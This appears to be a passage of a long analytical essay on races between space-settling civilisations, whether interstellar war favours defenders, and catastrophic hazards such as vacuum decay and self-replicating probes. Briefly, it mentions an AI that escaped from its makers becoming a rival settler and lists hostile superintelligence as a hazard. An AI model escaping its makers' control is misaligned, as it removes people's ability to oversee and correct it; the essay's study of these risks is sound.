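How much space the slower expander gets therefore depends on how far apart the two start. If they start on the same planet, it gets practically nothing. If they start 50,000 light-years apart in the same galaxy, it would get a ball of space about 2.5 million light-years in radius, roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. If they start a billion light-years apart, the ball's radius is about 50 billion light-years, far larger than the reachable universe, so the part of the boundary within reach is nearly a flat plane halfway between them.

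The table shows the slower expander's share of a region centred halfway between the two expanders. The region has a radius of 16 billion light-years, roughly that of the reachable universe.

| Starting distance | Slower has 99% of the faster one's speed | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 light-years (same galaxy) | 4 parts in a trillion | 0.0004% | 38% |
| 2.5 million light-years (neighbouring galaxies) | 0.00005% | 26% | 50% |
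| 100 million light-years | 3% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 billion light-years | 44% | 50% | 50% |

A pure expander that is 1 per cent faster would be a disaster for careful agents in its own galaxy, but only a modest problem for a civilisation a billion light-years away. The slower of two neighbours gets a substantial share only if the speed difference is about one part in a million or less.

The calculation leaves out three things. The first is that space expands. If both expanders keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass, expansion mainly limits how far they can get, which the fixed radius roughly allows for. But coasting craft slow down relative to those galaxies, so the ratio between the two expanders' speeds may change.

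Second, the formula lets the faster expander fly straight through the slower one's territory. That seems plausible for small probes, since nearly all of the territory is empty. But if the slower expander could block passage, the faster one would have to go around. At $k = 0.99$, the slower one's territory would then extend more than $400{,}000d$ directly away from its rival, instead of $99d$. Even if both started in the same galaxy, that is farther than the edge of the reachable universe, although the territory would be a narrow cone.

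Third, the two may not start at the same time. Suppose both set out from the same place, the faster at nearly the speed of light and the slower at $k = 0.99$. If the slower one has a head start of a million years, it stays ahead for about 99 million light-years and reaches everything within that distance first.

### Expanders that start far apart

Olson's 2014 model of growing bubbles covers the distant case more fully. It includes cosmic expansion and different starting times, and no expander can take territory that another already holds. Each strategy has an expansion speed, and a delay between the first probe's arrival and the full use of the matter there. A strategy's share of the universe depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed, so an expander that is ten times faster can be a thousand times rarer and take the same share.

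In one run, Olson compares expanders that move at half the speed of light with others that move at 1 per cent of light speed but appear 100,000 times as often. The product for the slow type is still only 80 per cent of that for the fast type, so large differences in speed matter even between distant civilisations.

Small differences in speed matter much less. Olson compares two kinds of expander. One travels at 52 per cent of light speed and takes 100 million years to use what it reaches, while the other travels at 50 per cent and takes 10 million. The faster kind captures more if it appears early, but the kind with the shorter delay does better when the universe is crowded.

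Starting early adds far more to a civilisation's final volume than a few per cent of extra speed. In Olson's baseline case, where everyone expands at half the speed of light, a very early civilisation can expect several hundred times the volume of one that appears today. Olson uses this case as a convenient example and doesn't present it as the most likely one. But the advantage follows from the geometry, because an early expander has more time before it meets a neighbour, and its volume grows with the cube of that time. A careful civilisation with a long head start could therefore end up much larger than a pure expander that appeared later, if it could hold its territory.

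### Whether burning a galaxy buys speed

How large a speed advantage a pure expander could gain is a question of engineering. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, starts from the most favourable case, in which a civilisation can turn matter into energy without loss. If it makes a fraction $f$ of its matter into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed is

$$v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}$$

A civilisation that burns half its matter to launch the rest as probes can send them at 87 per cent of the speed of light. Burning 90 per cent raises their speed to 99.5 per cent of light speed, and burning 99 per cent raises it to 99.995 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent takes eleven times as much energy per probe and leaves a tenth as many probes, but makes them only half a per cent faster. That gain would hardly change the division of territory with a rival a billion light-years away, but it would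 still be decisive against one in the same galaxy. The light limit alone therefore does not protect careful agents from fast neighbours.

Other limits apply well before a civilisation runs out of fuel. Even with a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light, a probe travelling at 99.5 per cent of light speed must carry about 19 times its final mass in fuel to brake. Thin interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. Sandberg estimates that this would heat a cube one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster. Dust also gets more dangerous with speed. If these limits are the same for everyone, a pure expander that has reached them can't go any faster, however much fuel it burns.

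Below those limits, extra fuel adds useful speed. With the fusion engine that Sandberg considers, a probe that can brake from 90 per cent of light speed needs about 23 times the launch mass of one that can brake from 80 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that their launches would take six hours of the Sun's output. With the extra fuel, they would take days or weeks of it, which is still far less than a galaxy's resources. A careful expander could also use that much energy and have nearly all its resources left. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system, converted perfectly into energy, could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the $10^{22}$ stars in the reachable universe, at about 96 per cent of light speed.

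Sandberg's numbers conflict with Hanson's picture partly because the journeys differ. In Hanson's model, colonists make many short flights, so selection acts over many generations and the time spent at each oasis matters. Sandberg mentions an estimate that a new arrival would need 40 years to put local resources to use. With a flight of ten light-years at nearly the speed of light, a generation then takes 50 years, and a colony that halved its building time through waste would advance two-thirds faster. On a flight of ten million light-years, saving the same 20 years would make a difference of two parts in a million. A pure expander might therefore win most of its home galaxy through waste, but the advantage would not carry over to expansion between galaxies.

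Rushing isn't always the fastest strategy either. Sandberg describes a race to a target 200 light-years away. One group uses 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take about 360 years if it left at once, but it can arrive after 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby systems. Waiting for better technology can also help. Over a billion light-years, a gain in speed of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so a gain of one part in a million would make up for a thousand years of careful thought. But this works only if the careful agent finds such an improvement and enough distance remains for it to overtake its rival.

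If two groups start from the same place with the same technology, the richer one can match every probe the poorer one sends and make its own slightly faster. The poorer group might concentrate on a few targets, but the richer can respond if it sees the plan, so secrecy becomes valuable. Once both reach the speed limit, extra resources can only add more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. The race then becomes wasteful again, because each group can improve its chance of arriving first by sending more probes, and only the value of what it could win limits how many are worth sending. Two goal-directed groups would both gain by agreeing to send fewer.

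Sandberg concludes that fast settlement need not use up significant resources, but that uncoordinated settlement still might. He argues that most of the value of matter comes from using it in the far future, and that using it too early could reduce that value by a factor of $10^{30}$. Settlers who fear that a rival will take their galaxy have a reason to use its matter now. They would have to agree on rules before they set out, because probes in distant galaxies eventually lose contact and can no longer enforce rules on each other.

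## Whether settled galaxies can be conquered

Defence dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. If this is true in space, an expansionist agent threatens unclaimed galaxies far more than settled ones, and a civilisation could protect itself by guarding what it has.

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) concludes that a civilisation attacking another galaxy would have to spend far more energy than the defender and would almost never wipe the defender out. It imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart, with a single civilisation spanning each galaxy. It assumes that both sides have the best technology physics allows, that neither has more than about ten times the other's resources, and that nothing travels faster than light. Millidge is an AI researcher and warns that he is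 not a physicist. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2026 video. Several of the figures both men give are wrong, but correcting them mostly helps the defender.

### Lasers

A civilisation with a Dyson swarm around every star could use the swarms to power lasers. Hardly any matter lies between the galaxies to absorb the light, so nearly all the energy would arrive. It would also arrive without warning, because no signal can outrun it. Millidge supposes that the attacker aims a whole galaxy's output, about $10^{35}$ watts, at a target a few hundred kilometres across, and says that this would vaporise Earth in 10 microseconds. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about $2.2 \times 10^{32}$ joules, so the time is really

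$$t = \frac{2.2 \times 10^{32}\ \text{J}}{10^{35}\ \text{W}} \approx 2\ \text{milliseconds}$$

This is 200 times as long, though it would make no difference to anyone on Earth.

His mistake about the size of the laser is larger. Light spreads out as it travels, and it spreads less if it comes from a wider source. To concentrate light of wavelength $\lambda$ on a spot of radius $r$ at a distance $L$, a laser needs an aperture (the width of the surface that emits the light) of about

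$$D \approx \frac{1.22\,\lambda L}{r}$$

For visible light and a 300-kilometre spot, $D$ is about 50 million kilometres, a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge gives apertures "thousands of kilometers across", which are roughly 10,000 times too small. He applies the same physics correctly to telescopes, saying that an array must be 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun to make out a one-kilometre feature in Andromeda. A 300-kilometre spot needs an array 1/300 as wide. An anonymous critic caught the mistake in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* but overestimated the aperture needed. The critic's figure of $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ metres would focus the beam on a spot no more than 160 metres in radius.

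A laser of the size Millidge imagines would still destroy a planet. From an aperture of 5,000 kilometres, the light would cover a circle about three million kilometres in radius, and Earth would receive only four millionths of it. At $10^{35}$ watts, that would deliver enough energy to pull the planet apart in about nine minutes. Separate beams can also add their heat together without being in step. This answers the critic's other objection, that nobody could keep lasers in step across a galaxy because a signal takes some 100,000 years to cross it. The lasers' owners only need to aim them at the same place and fire on a timetable they drew up long before.

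Delay protects the defender. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict five million years of movement. Millidge thinks the orbits of stars are regular enough for this, which would make anything that stays close to a star an easy target. Planets are harder to predict than he implies. To place Earth within 300 kilometres along its orbit after five million years, the attacker would need to know the length of the year to about two microseconds, and the other planets keep changing it. But the attacker could flood the whole orbit with light instead. Even spread that widely, a galaxy's output would bring Earth enough energy to boil away the oceans in about 20 seconds and to pull the planet apart in two weeks.

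A habitat that changes course is far safer. Suppose it changes its velocity by one kilometre per second just after the attacker's last view of it. Five million years later, it could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of where it would otherwise have been. If the attacker spreads its galaxy's entire output over a circle of that radius, the habitat receives 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth of the intensity of sunlight at Earth. If the attacker instead sweeps a narrow beam across the circle, hitting a thousand 300-kilometre spots every second, one sweep takes about nine trillion years. But if the habitat changes its velocity by only one metre per second, the circle is so much smaller that the spread-out beam would be about 900 times as bright as sunlight.

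Millidge therefore advises a defender not to live around stars. It should extract their hydrogen and divide it among billions of habitats, each with fuel for billions of years and an orbit that changes at random every few thousand years. Anything that has to stay in one place, such as a power plant at the black hole in the galaxy's centre, should be expendable. The anonymous critic replies that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones, so an enemy can see them just as well. But the enemy sees where the habitats were millions of years ago. The critic has a stronger case against Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole, because the black hole's gravity bends passing light into the space behind it.

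A civilisation that scatters for defence uses energy less efficiently than one that builds Dyson swarms. Its minds are also slower, because a fast, powerful mind needs its parts close together to keep signal delays short. A defender can't wait for a sign of attack before scattering, because a laser beam arrives without warning and the equipment that fires it also has peaceful uses, such as beaming power between stars. Every civilisation that takes the danger seriously therefore has to accept slower minds and less usable energy, even if nobody ever attacks.

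### Relativistic projectiles

An attacker can only hit a dodging target with a weapon that can change course. A relativistic projectile is an object fired at a large fraction of light speed, which destroys by impact alone. At 90 per cent of light speed, a golf ball carries more energy than a million tonnes of TNT. Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and small engines to correct its course. At 10,000 light-years from the target, its sensors show the target as it was 10,000 years earlier, but this delay shrinks as the projectile approaches. Millidge imagines trillions of these projectiles, many of which split into smaller pieces near the target so that the defender has more to stop.

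Projectiles travel slower than light, however, so the defender can see them coming. If it sees a launch at distance $d$ and the projectile travels at speed $v$, the warning time is

$$t = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{d}{c}$$

Projectiles launched from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed would give about 280,000 years of warning, slightly more than the 250,000 that Millidge and Wiblin give. The warning falls to about 25,000 years at 99 per cent and 2,500 at 99.9 per cent. The attacker may not be able to go much faster than that, because interstellar gas would heat the projectiles as it heats Sandberg's fastest probes.

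The defender may not see the launch, but the formula also works if $d$ is the distance at which the defender first spots the projectile. At 90 per cent of light speed, a projectile spotted 1,000 light-years away gives 110 years of warning, and one spotted a light-hour away gives less than seven minutes.

Much therefore depends on whether the defender can detect the attacker's projectiles. An attacker can keep them cold and dark and radiate their heat backwards, away from the target. A defender can place sensors hundreds of thousands of light-years outside its galaxy, and scatter dust along the likely approaches to damage the projectiles and make them glow. Millidge expects the defender to detect them, because almost nothing in nature resembles a cold lump moving at nearly the speed of light, but he doesn't claim that this is certain.

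Once a defender has found a projectile, deflecting it is enough, because space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will probably never hit anything. A laser can burn away part of the surface, blind the sensors and push the projectile sideways. The projectile can steer back only until its fuel runs out, whereas the laser can draw power from a star. Millidge calls this a nudge, and the anonymous critic objects that it would take about $10^{20}$ joules to push a million-tonne projectile sideways at 25 metres per second. But accelerating the same projectile to 90 per cent of light speed takes about $10^{26}$ joules, a million times as much. A defender that spots the projectile late has to push harder, which reduces its advantage, but the push could take many times more energy and still need far less than the launch.

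### Invasion fleets

An expansionist agent could destroy things in a galaxy with lasers and projectiles, but to use the galaxy it would have to slow down and land there. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, stopping a 500-tonne replicator from 80 per cent of light speed would take a launch mass of 250 million tonnes. A braking rocket points its exhaust towards the defenders, which Millidge thinks would make a large fleet visible for thousands of years. Any invaders that survived would be 2.5 million light-years from their own supplies, fighting an enemy with its industry all around it.

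Critics point out that a ship can brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, a large field that drags on the thin gas the ship passes through. Millidge answers that the drag gives off radiation in every direction and so reveals the ship anyway. That is a good answer for a fleet, but not for a very small probe. A probe and sail with a combined mass of one kilogram, braking from 80 per cent of light speed over 1,000 years, would shed about two megawatts on average, no more than a wind turbine produces. That would be very hard to see across light-years.

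Millidge and Wiblin also worry about small probes, and both describe self-replicating probes as the attacker's long-term strategy. After the bombardment has opened gaps in the sensor network, a few probes get through, use the wreckage to copy themselves, and build lasers. These lasers fire from inside the galaxy, with delays of centuries or millennia instead of millions of years. Wiblin concedes that the defender's system for catching probes has to work almost perfectly while under fire. If an attacker sent all 1.5 billion probes from Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch to the same galaxy, and the defenders stopped all but one in a million, 1,500 would still land.

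A replicator that has landed still needs time to build, though. If a Dyson swarm takes 31 years, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, a defender within about 15 light-years could see the work start and hit the site with a laser beam before it was finished. Replicators would have little chance in a galaxy with a watchful garrison that close to every star. But they could lie dormant. Millidge advises defenders to hide spare factories, cold and inactive, on obscure orbits for millions of years. If defenders can do this, invaders can probably hide probes the same way and wait until the garrisons are gone or have stopped looking.

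### Whether an attack would pay

Millidge argues that even a paperclip maximiser, the agent that people fear most, would not start a war once every galaxy has an owner. In his view, the war would use up more resources than the maximiser could win, so it would end up with fewer paperclips.

His critic calls this circular, because Millidge assumes two equal sides and equal sides tend to reach a stalemate. But the economic part of the argument doesn't need equality. Suppose that an attacker has to spend $k$ times as much as the defender to overcome its defences. A defender that spends $D$ makes conquest unprofitable as soon as

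$$kD > G$$

where $G$ is what its galaxy would be worth to the attacker. If $k$ is 100, the defender needs to set aside about 1 per cent of its galaxy. An attacker with 1,000 galaxies could easily afford to win, but it would still spend more than one galaxy to get one. A gap in technology is more dangerous than a gap in size, because better weapons lower $k$ itself. Nobody knows how large $k$ is. Energy alone suggests a ratio of up to a million for deflecting projectiles, but the defender also pays for its sensors and for everything it gives up by scattering.

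A paperclip maximiser doesn't attack other galaxies because it can't make paperclips with the energy it uses on war. A pure expander might act differently. If it values consuming resources as fast as possible, war is another way to consume them, and it may win a second galaxy to consume. If it values its own size, it would hold back, since a losing war would make it smaller. Carlsmith's "locusts" value both growth and consumption, so Millidge's argument is less reassuring about them than about goal-directed expanders.

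Millidge makes an exception for attackers who want another civilisation gone for ideological reasons. They could keep up a siege indefinitely using a small but significant share of their energy. In an interview with Wiblin, Sandberg gives an example of an attacker with better motives, a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and wants to take resources from neighbours who cause it. Such attackers would probably fail to wipe out a scattered defender, but the defender could never safely build anything large and fixed again.

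Young civilisations are the other exception. One that has just filled its galaxy with Dyson swarms, and hasn't learned to scatter, could lose nearly everything in a surprise attack. The attacker would map its targets for millions of years, then time the lasers and projectiles to arrive together. At 90 per cent of light speed, the projectiles would have to leave 280,000 years before the beams, so the surprise depends on nobody noticing them on the way. The attacker would have to continue without knowing whether its opening salvo had worked, because it would see the results only five million years after firing.

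Humanity is much more exposed than a settled galaxy, with nearly everything it has on one planet. Millidge recommends moving part of civilisation to freely moving habitats as soon as possible. The speed of light makes this less urgent than it sounds. Anyone in Andromeda who looks at Earth today sees it as it was before *Homo sapiens* existed. An attacker that waits for signs of industry would have to be within about 600 light-years to hit Earth in the next 1,000 years. One that fires at any sign of life could have done so hundreds of millions of years ago, so Earth's survival is some evidence against hostile neighbours.

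### How the balance changes with distance

Millidge thinks the defender's advantage in a war between galaxies comes mostly from the distance between them. He finds attack and defence much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy, with only a small advantage for the defender. The table applies the same two measures at several distances: how far a target can stray from its predicted position after a velocity change of one kilometre per second, and how much warning a defender who sees the launch has before the projectile arrives.

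| Distance between the sides | Delay before a beam arrives, counted from the attacker's last view | How far the target can stray | Warning at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour (one planetary system) | 2 hours | 7,200 km | 7 minutes |
| 5 light-years (neighbouring stars) | 10 years | Twice the distance from Earth to the Sun | 7 months |
| 50,000 light-years (half a galaxy) | 100,000 years | 0.3 light-years | 5,600 years |
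| 2.5 million light-years (neighbouring galaxies) | 5 million years | 17 light-years | 280,000 years |
| 100 million light-years | 200 million years | 670 light-years | 11 million years |

The area an attacker has to cover grows with the square of the distance. A rival halfway across the same galaxy is 50 times closer than one in Andromeda, so it can concentrate its beams 2,500 times as much.

Sandberg agrees that the balance depends on scale, but he thinks it shifts back and forth as distances grow, rather than steadily towards defence. In Earth orbit, everything is close together, and lasers, missiles and debris are deadly. Someone on Mars is safer because a missile from Earth takes months to arrive, so they can move out of its way. As civilisations get better at interstellar travel, whole planetary systems may come within easy reach, and war could become practical again. On the scale of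 a galaxy, a conflict might again take too long to set up. He expects the largest scales to be peaceful because the expansion of the universe carries distant regions apart until they can't even exchange signals.

The balance between attack and defence can also shift over shorter distances. According to Inkstick, an online magazine, constellations of thousands of satellites are already tipping the balance in Earth orbit decisively towards defence. This is a small-scale version of Millidge's scattering, since no single satellite is worth much as a target. Defenders can also lose the protection of distance. Gravity holds the Milky Way and Andromeda together against the expansion of space, and the two may eventually merge. If they do, two civilisations that had relied on 2.5 million light-years of empty space for protection would share a single galaxy.

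### What the analysis leaves out

Millidge sets aside wormholes, time travel and anything faster than light, and admits that the analysis can't be relied on if any of them is possible. A civilisation with billions of years to do physics may also find weapons nobody has thought of, including some that spread by themselves once released. Discoveries could also help defenders, for example by making projectiles easier to detect. But defence dominance is a claim about every possible weapon, so a single exception could overturn it even if other discoveries helped defenders.

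Millidge also leaves out spying, hacking and persuasion, which matter because a message travels at the speed of light, takes few resources to send and doesn't need to brake. He expects defenders to win here too, because cryptography strongly favours the defender when the two sides are equally capable, and because he assumes that a mature AI civilisation is unified and constantly corrects its own errors. But error correction doesn't help a mind that finds a message's argument convincing and changes its plans. A defender can refuse to listen to strangers, but it then gives up the chance to negotiate with them.

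One commenter in an online discussion of Carlsmith's locusts puts the chance that space favours defenders at about 80 per cent. The commenter infers that leaving pure expanders entirely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, assuming that they take everything if attack is easy and nothing if it is hard. It seems too pessimistic to assume they would take everything if attack is easy, because careful agents could fight too. Even if attack is hard, a slightly faster pure expander from the same planet could reach nearly every galaxy first, without having to conquer anyone. The 20 per cent therefore covers only what pure expanders would take by force. The commenter also concedes that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge, in which case defence would take a lot of resources even if it worked.

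### A universe divided by first arrival

If defence dominates, each galaxy stays with whoever settles it first. Millidge expects a universe of cleanly separated territories, with short wars only in galaxies that two colonisers reach at about the same time.

Such wars could be common among rivals that set out from the same place. If their speeds differ by one part in a million, they reach a galaxy ten million light-years away only ten years apart. By the estimate Sandberg mentions, ten years is too short to put even local resources to use. Spreading through the rest of the galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years. Neither side would have a mature defence, and defenders have much less of an advantage when the fighting is within one galaxy. An AI that escaped from its makers would be this kind of rival to them. Two civilisations that began a billion light-years apart would meet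 only along the boundary between their territories, and both would have had time to fortify most of what lay behind it.

Wiblin describes the settlement phase as a land grab that lasts a few million years and permanently decides who owns what. That is about right for a single galaxy if the settlers travel fast, but they would need billions of years to reach the most distant galaxies, and the incentive he describes applies throughout that period. If nobody can retake a galaxy, arriving second is as bad as never arriving, so secure borders give everyone a stronger reason to hurry while galaxies are still unclaimed. Good defences would partly offset this by helping slow, careful expanders, because faster rivals could no longer take a short cut through their territory.

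Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists lasting defence dominance as one development that could make early outcomes permanent, because it would keep outsiders from interfering with whoever was in control. This would protect bad owners as much as good ones. Once a pure expander had fortified a galaxy, its neighbours would need ruinous amounts of resources to remove it, just as it would to remove them.

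## Stopping such agents before they leave home

The easiest time to stop a pure expander is before its first probe leaves. Until then, it is in the same planetary system as its makers, who can see most of what it builds. Once people have settled many stars, any settlement could build another expander, and a warning takes years to travel between neighbouring stars.

### The argument from many settlements

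Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that settling space makes civilisation less safe in the long run. Having settlements on several planets protects against disasters that ruin only one, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. But some disasters spread by themselves, and if one settlement releases one, distance doesn't protect the others. Every new settlement therefore adds a place where such a disaster could start.

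Suppose that each of $N$ settlements has a probability $p$ of releasing it in a given century, and that the settlements act independently. The chance that at least one does so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a billion, the total risk is 0.1 per cent for a million settlements, 63 per cent for a billion, and 99.995 per cent for ten billion. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent per century in a galaxy of 100 billion settled systems, each system would have to keep its own risk to one in ten trillion.

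The insurance is still worth something at first. The philosopher Toby Ord, responding to Stone, proposed a model in which each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle the dead planets. With $n$ planets, the chance of losing everything in a century is roughly

$$0.1^n + n \times 10^{-6}$$

The probability is 10 per cent for one planet and 1 per cent for two. It falls to a minimum of seven in a million at six planets, then rises. The exact calculation again gives 63 per cent at a million planets. Ord chose the inputs arbitrarily, so the number six has no special significance.

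Any constant risk, however small, adds up to near certainty over enough centuries. A civilisation can hope to last indefinitely only if its total risk per century keeps falling. If the risk were 1 per cent in one century and halved in each century after that, the risk over all time would be about 2 per cent.

### Which hazards physics supports

Stone lists ten hazards and guesses how likely each is to be possible and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if it happened.

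| Hazard | Support from physics | Possible? (Stone) | Would it end a galactic civilisation? (Stone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | No known law forbids them | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligence | No known law forbids it | 100% | 80% |
| Attack by another civilisation | Nobody has found one | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | Predicted by the leading theory of particles, if that theory holds at untested energies | 50% | 100% |
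| Strange matter that converts other matter | Hypothetical, never observed | 20% | 80% |
| Time travel | Not clearly ruled out | 10% | 50% |
| Decay of protons or neutrons | Speculative, and probably local | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to the constants of nature | Speculative | 10% | 100% |
| Contact with another universe | Speculative | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or loss of its values | Not a question of physics | 10% | 100% |

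If these guesses were independent, there would be a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one hazard is both possible and deadly. But the top three all depend on whether attack beats defence. Without them the figure falls to 74 per cent, and without vacuum decay as well it falls to 48 per cent. Most of that 48 per cent comes from entries that Stone put at 10 per cent for lack of better information.

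Vacuum decay deserves the closest look, because nobody has proposed a defence against it. In modern physics, particles are disturbances in fields that fill all of space, and the vacuum is what remains when the fields have settled. They may not have settled at their lowest energy. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares this "false vacuum" to a boulder in a valley, with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. Quantum mechanics allows a field to reach the deeper valley without the energy to climb the hill. If this happened in a large enough region, a bubble of the new vacuum would form and destroy everything it reached. It would grow at nearly the speed of light, so it would arrive almost as soon as the first sign of it.

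This could happen spontaneously, but Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that it would take a very long time even at a rate 10,000 times higher than expected. A galactic civilisation would worry more about whether somebody could trigger it.

Physicists disagree sharply about whether the vacuum is false. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey sent to 105 specialists, 20 of whom answered. Their average estimate of the chance of a false vacuum was 45.6 per cent. Seven put it at 10 per cent or less and seven at 70 per cent or more. The other six said 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

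The survey then asked whether, if the vacuum is false, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven physicists gave this no chance, and five gave it at least 90 per cent. The published average of 18.8 per cent must be a mistake, because those five answers, together with one of 10 per cent and one of 50, bring the average to at least 25.5 per cent. Hardly anyone gave an answer near either figure. Stone and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave low answers because they feared headlines about dangerous particle colliders.

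The most common reason for answering zero was that nature would already have triggered the decay. *Destroying the universe* (2026) applies that argument to particle colliders and concludes that the next few generations should be safe. The most energetic cosmic ray ever detected would hit a stationary proton with about 50 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider, and many such collisions have happened in Earth's history. But each of these collisions involves only two particles, and the paper argues that triggering decay would take an enormous number of Higgs bosons, packed into a tiny region and moving in step. Their total energy would be less than a kilojoule, about a quarter of a food calorie, but nothing in nature arranges them this way and no known technology could.

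Tiny black holes might also trigger vacuum decay, although physicists disagree about whether they would. With existing methods, making one by colliding two particles would take an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* describes a smaller design, the size of the Oort cloud of comets around the solar system, and calls the possibility a concern for all civilisations. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25 per cent. This combines a 10 per cent chance through the Higgs field with a 16 per cent chance through quantum gravity, for which there is no tested theory.

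Stone is more pessimistic, holding that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything that physics permits. One reader objected that physics permits some things that no one could bring about. For example, it permits a black hole of $10^{100}$ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about $10^{53}$ kilograms of matter.

Strange matter has less support as a threat. Collisions between neutron stars might release droplets of it, and in the dangerous version of the hypothesis, each droplet would convert whatever it touched into more strange matter. But neutron stars have been colliding for billions of years, and the galaxy is still full of ordinary stars and planets.

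A pure expander would have no reason to trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy the resources it wants to consume. An accident is a more likely cause, as is someone who wants everything to end. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to stop suffering across a galaxy. Self-replicating machines are the most relevant hazard here, because an expansionist agent could be one. In 2025 Stone could not imagine a defence against a probe that studies a defender's weapons and redesigns itself to beat them. Stone has since moved towards the view that defenders have the advantage, and now thinks replicators may be easy to stop unless they can first build up their strength in empty space. That fits Millidge's case for defence dominance, and it makes unsettled regions the main place to watch.

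### When the risk stops growing

The 63 per cent figure applies only if the weapon is possible. If there is a 25 per cent chance that it is, the risk from a billion settlements falls to 16 per cent, and it cannot exceed 25 per cent however many settlements there are. Long survival would then be some evidence that the weapon doesn't exist, although only survivors could make that observation.

Whether settlements act independently matters even more. If all billion settlements run copies of one AI, so alike that either all of them would release the weapon or none would, the total risk is one in a billion, and adding settlements does not raise it. If the settlements descend from 1,000 separately designed founders, and each founder's descendants behave alike, the risk is one in a million. The drawback of sharing a design is that a flaw in it affects every copy. Safeguards that settlements develop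 separately avoid this drawback, and if they reduced $p$ a thousandfold, the 63 per cent risk would fall to 0.1 per cent.

Even a weapon that works might not reach everyone. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread from one galaxy at the speed of light, while bubbles of new vacuum start at random in the galaxies they have just reached. A bubble that starts behind the frontier can't catch up with it, and the expansion of space limits how far any bubble gets. Let $n$ be the number of bubbles to expect within the reachable region. When $n$ is large, the model implies that the share of galaxies that escape is about

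$$\frac{12}{n}$$

If 1,000 bubbles are expected, about 1 per cent of galaxies escape. The share rises to 11 per cent with 100 expected bubbles and 95 per cent with one. Galaxies near the starting point are the most exposed. Slower settlers do worse because bubbles can overtake their frontier, and enough bubbles would then destroy almost everything.

### Limiting power, divergence or numbers

Stone has since grouped the possible remedies by the condition they remove. The danger arises only if actors are powerful enough to release the weapon, make their decisions independently, and are numerous. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent it.

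Limiting power could mean capping the matter and energy each settlement may own below what the most dangerous experiments need. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else could police the cap, or neighbours could agree to act together against any settlement that exceeded it. But settlements could pool their resources, and the enforcer could become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. A cap also does little against weapons that need few resources, such as a single replicator.

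Limiting divergence means making settlements behave alike where it matters. The same AI could run each of them and receive updates from a common centre, though the centre would then be a single point of failure. Stone also thinks that advanced civilisations might come to agree on moral questions by themselves. They would only have to agree not to risk destroying everyone, but somebody who believes that existence contains more suffering than good might reject even this. Preventing suffering on a vast scale would therefore also remove a motive for destroying everyone.

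One of Stone's readers argued that the problem will solve itself, because a superintelligence will govern the physical world long before there are settlements around other stars. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before that happens. Stone cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose median date for the first crewed interstellar mission was 2248. That leaves a lot of time for a superintelligence to take control first, but an uncrewed probe could leave much sooner.

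A civilisation could limit the number of actors without limiting its territory. Machines with no plans of their own could collect energy and materials from other stars and send them home. People could live in virtual worlds that give them no control over anything outside, or in settlements without advanced technology. Whoever ran the machines would still be powerful, and these arrangements would have to last as long as the danger did.

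### Rules before departure

A ban on creating pure expanders is the most direct measure, and Carlsmith gives it as an example of what controlling competition would involve. It would be hard to enforce, because developers might train a pure expander without meaning to, and inspectors might have to examine an AI's internal workings to tell whether it wants growth for its own sake or only as a means. The ban would also have to prevent every pure expander, since even one would pose the threat.

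Rules on launches are easier to check, at least for now. Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion craft, launched at 80 per cent of light speed, would carry about $9 \times 10^{20}$ joules, as much as humanity uses in 17 months. Nobody could launch one in secret today. With a Dyson swarm, the same launch would use about two microseconds of the Sun's output, so the rules need to be working before anyone owns a swarm.

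Slow probes are easier to hide, because a tonne moving at 1 per cent of light speed carries only as much energy as humanity uses in about four minutes. But they leave time to respond. After 100 years such a probe would be one light-year away, and a craft moving at half the speed of light could overtake it in about two years if the pursuers knew where to look. Stone suggests that later, faster missions could catch up with early settlers and invite them to accept common rules, though the settlers might refuse.

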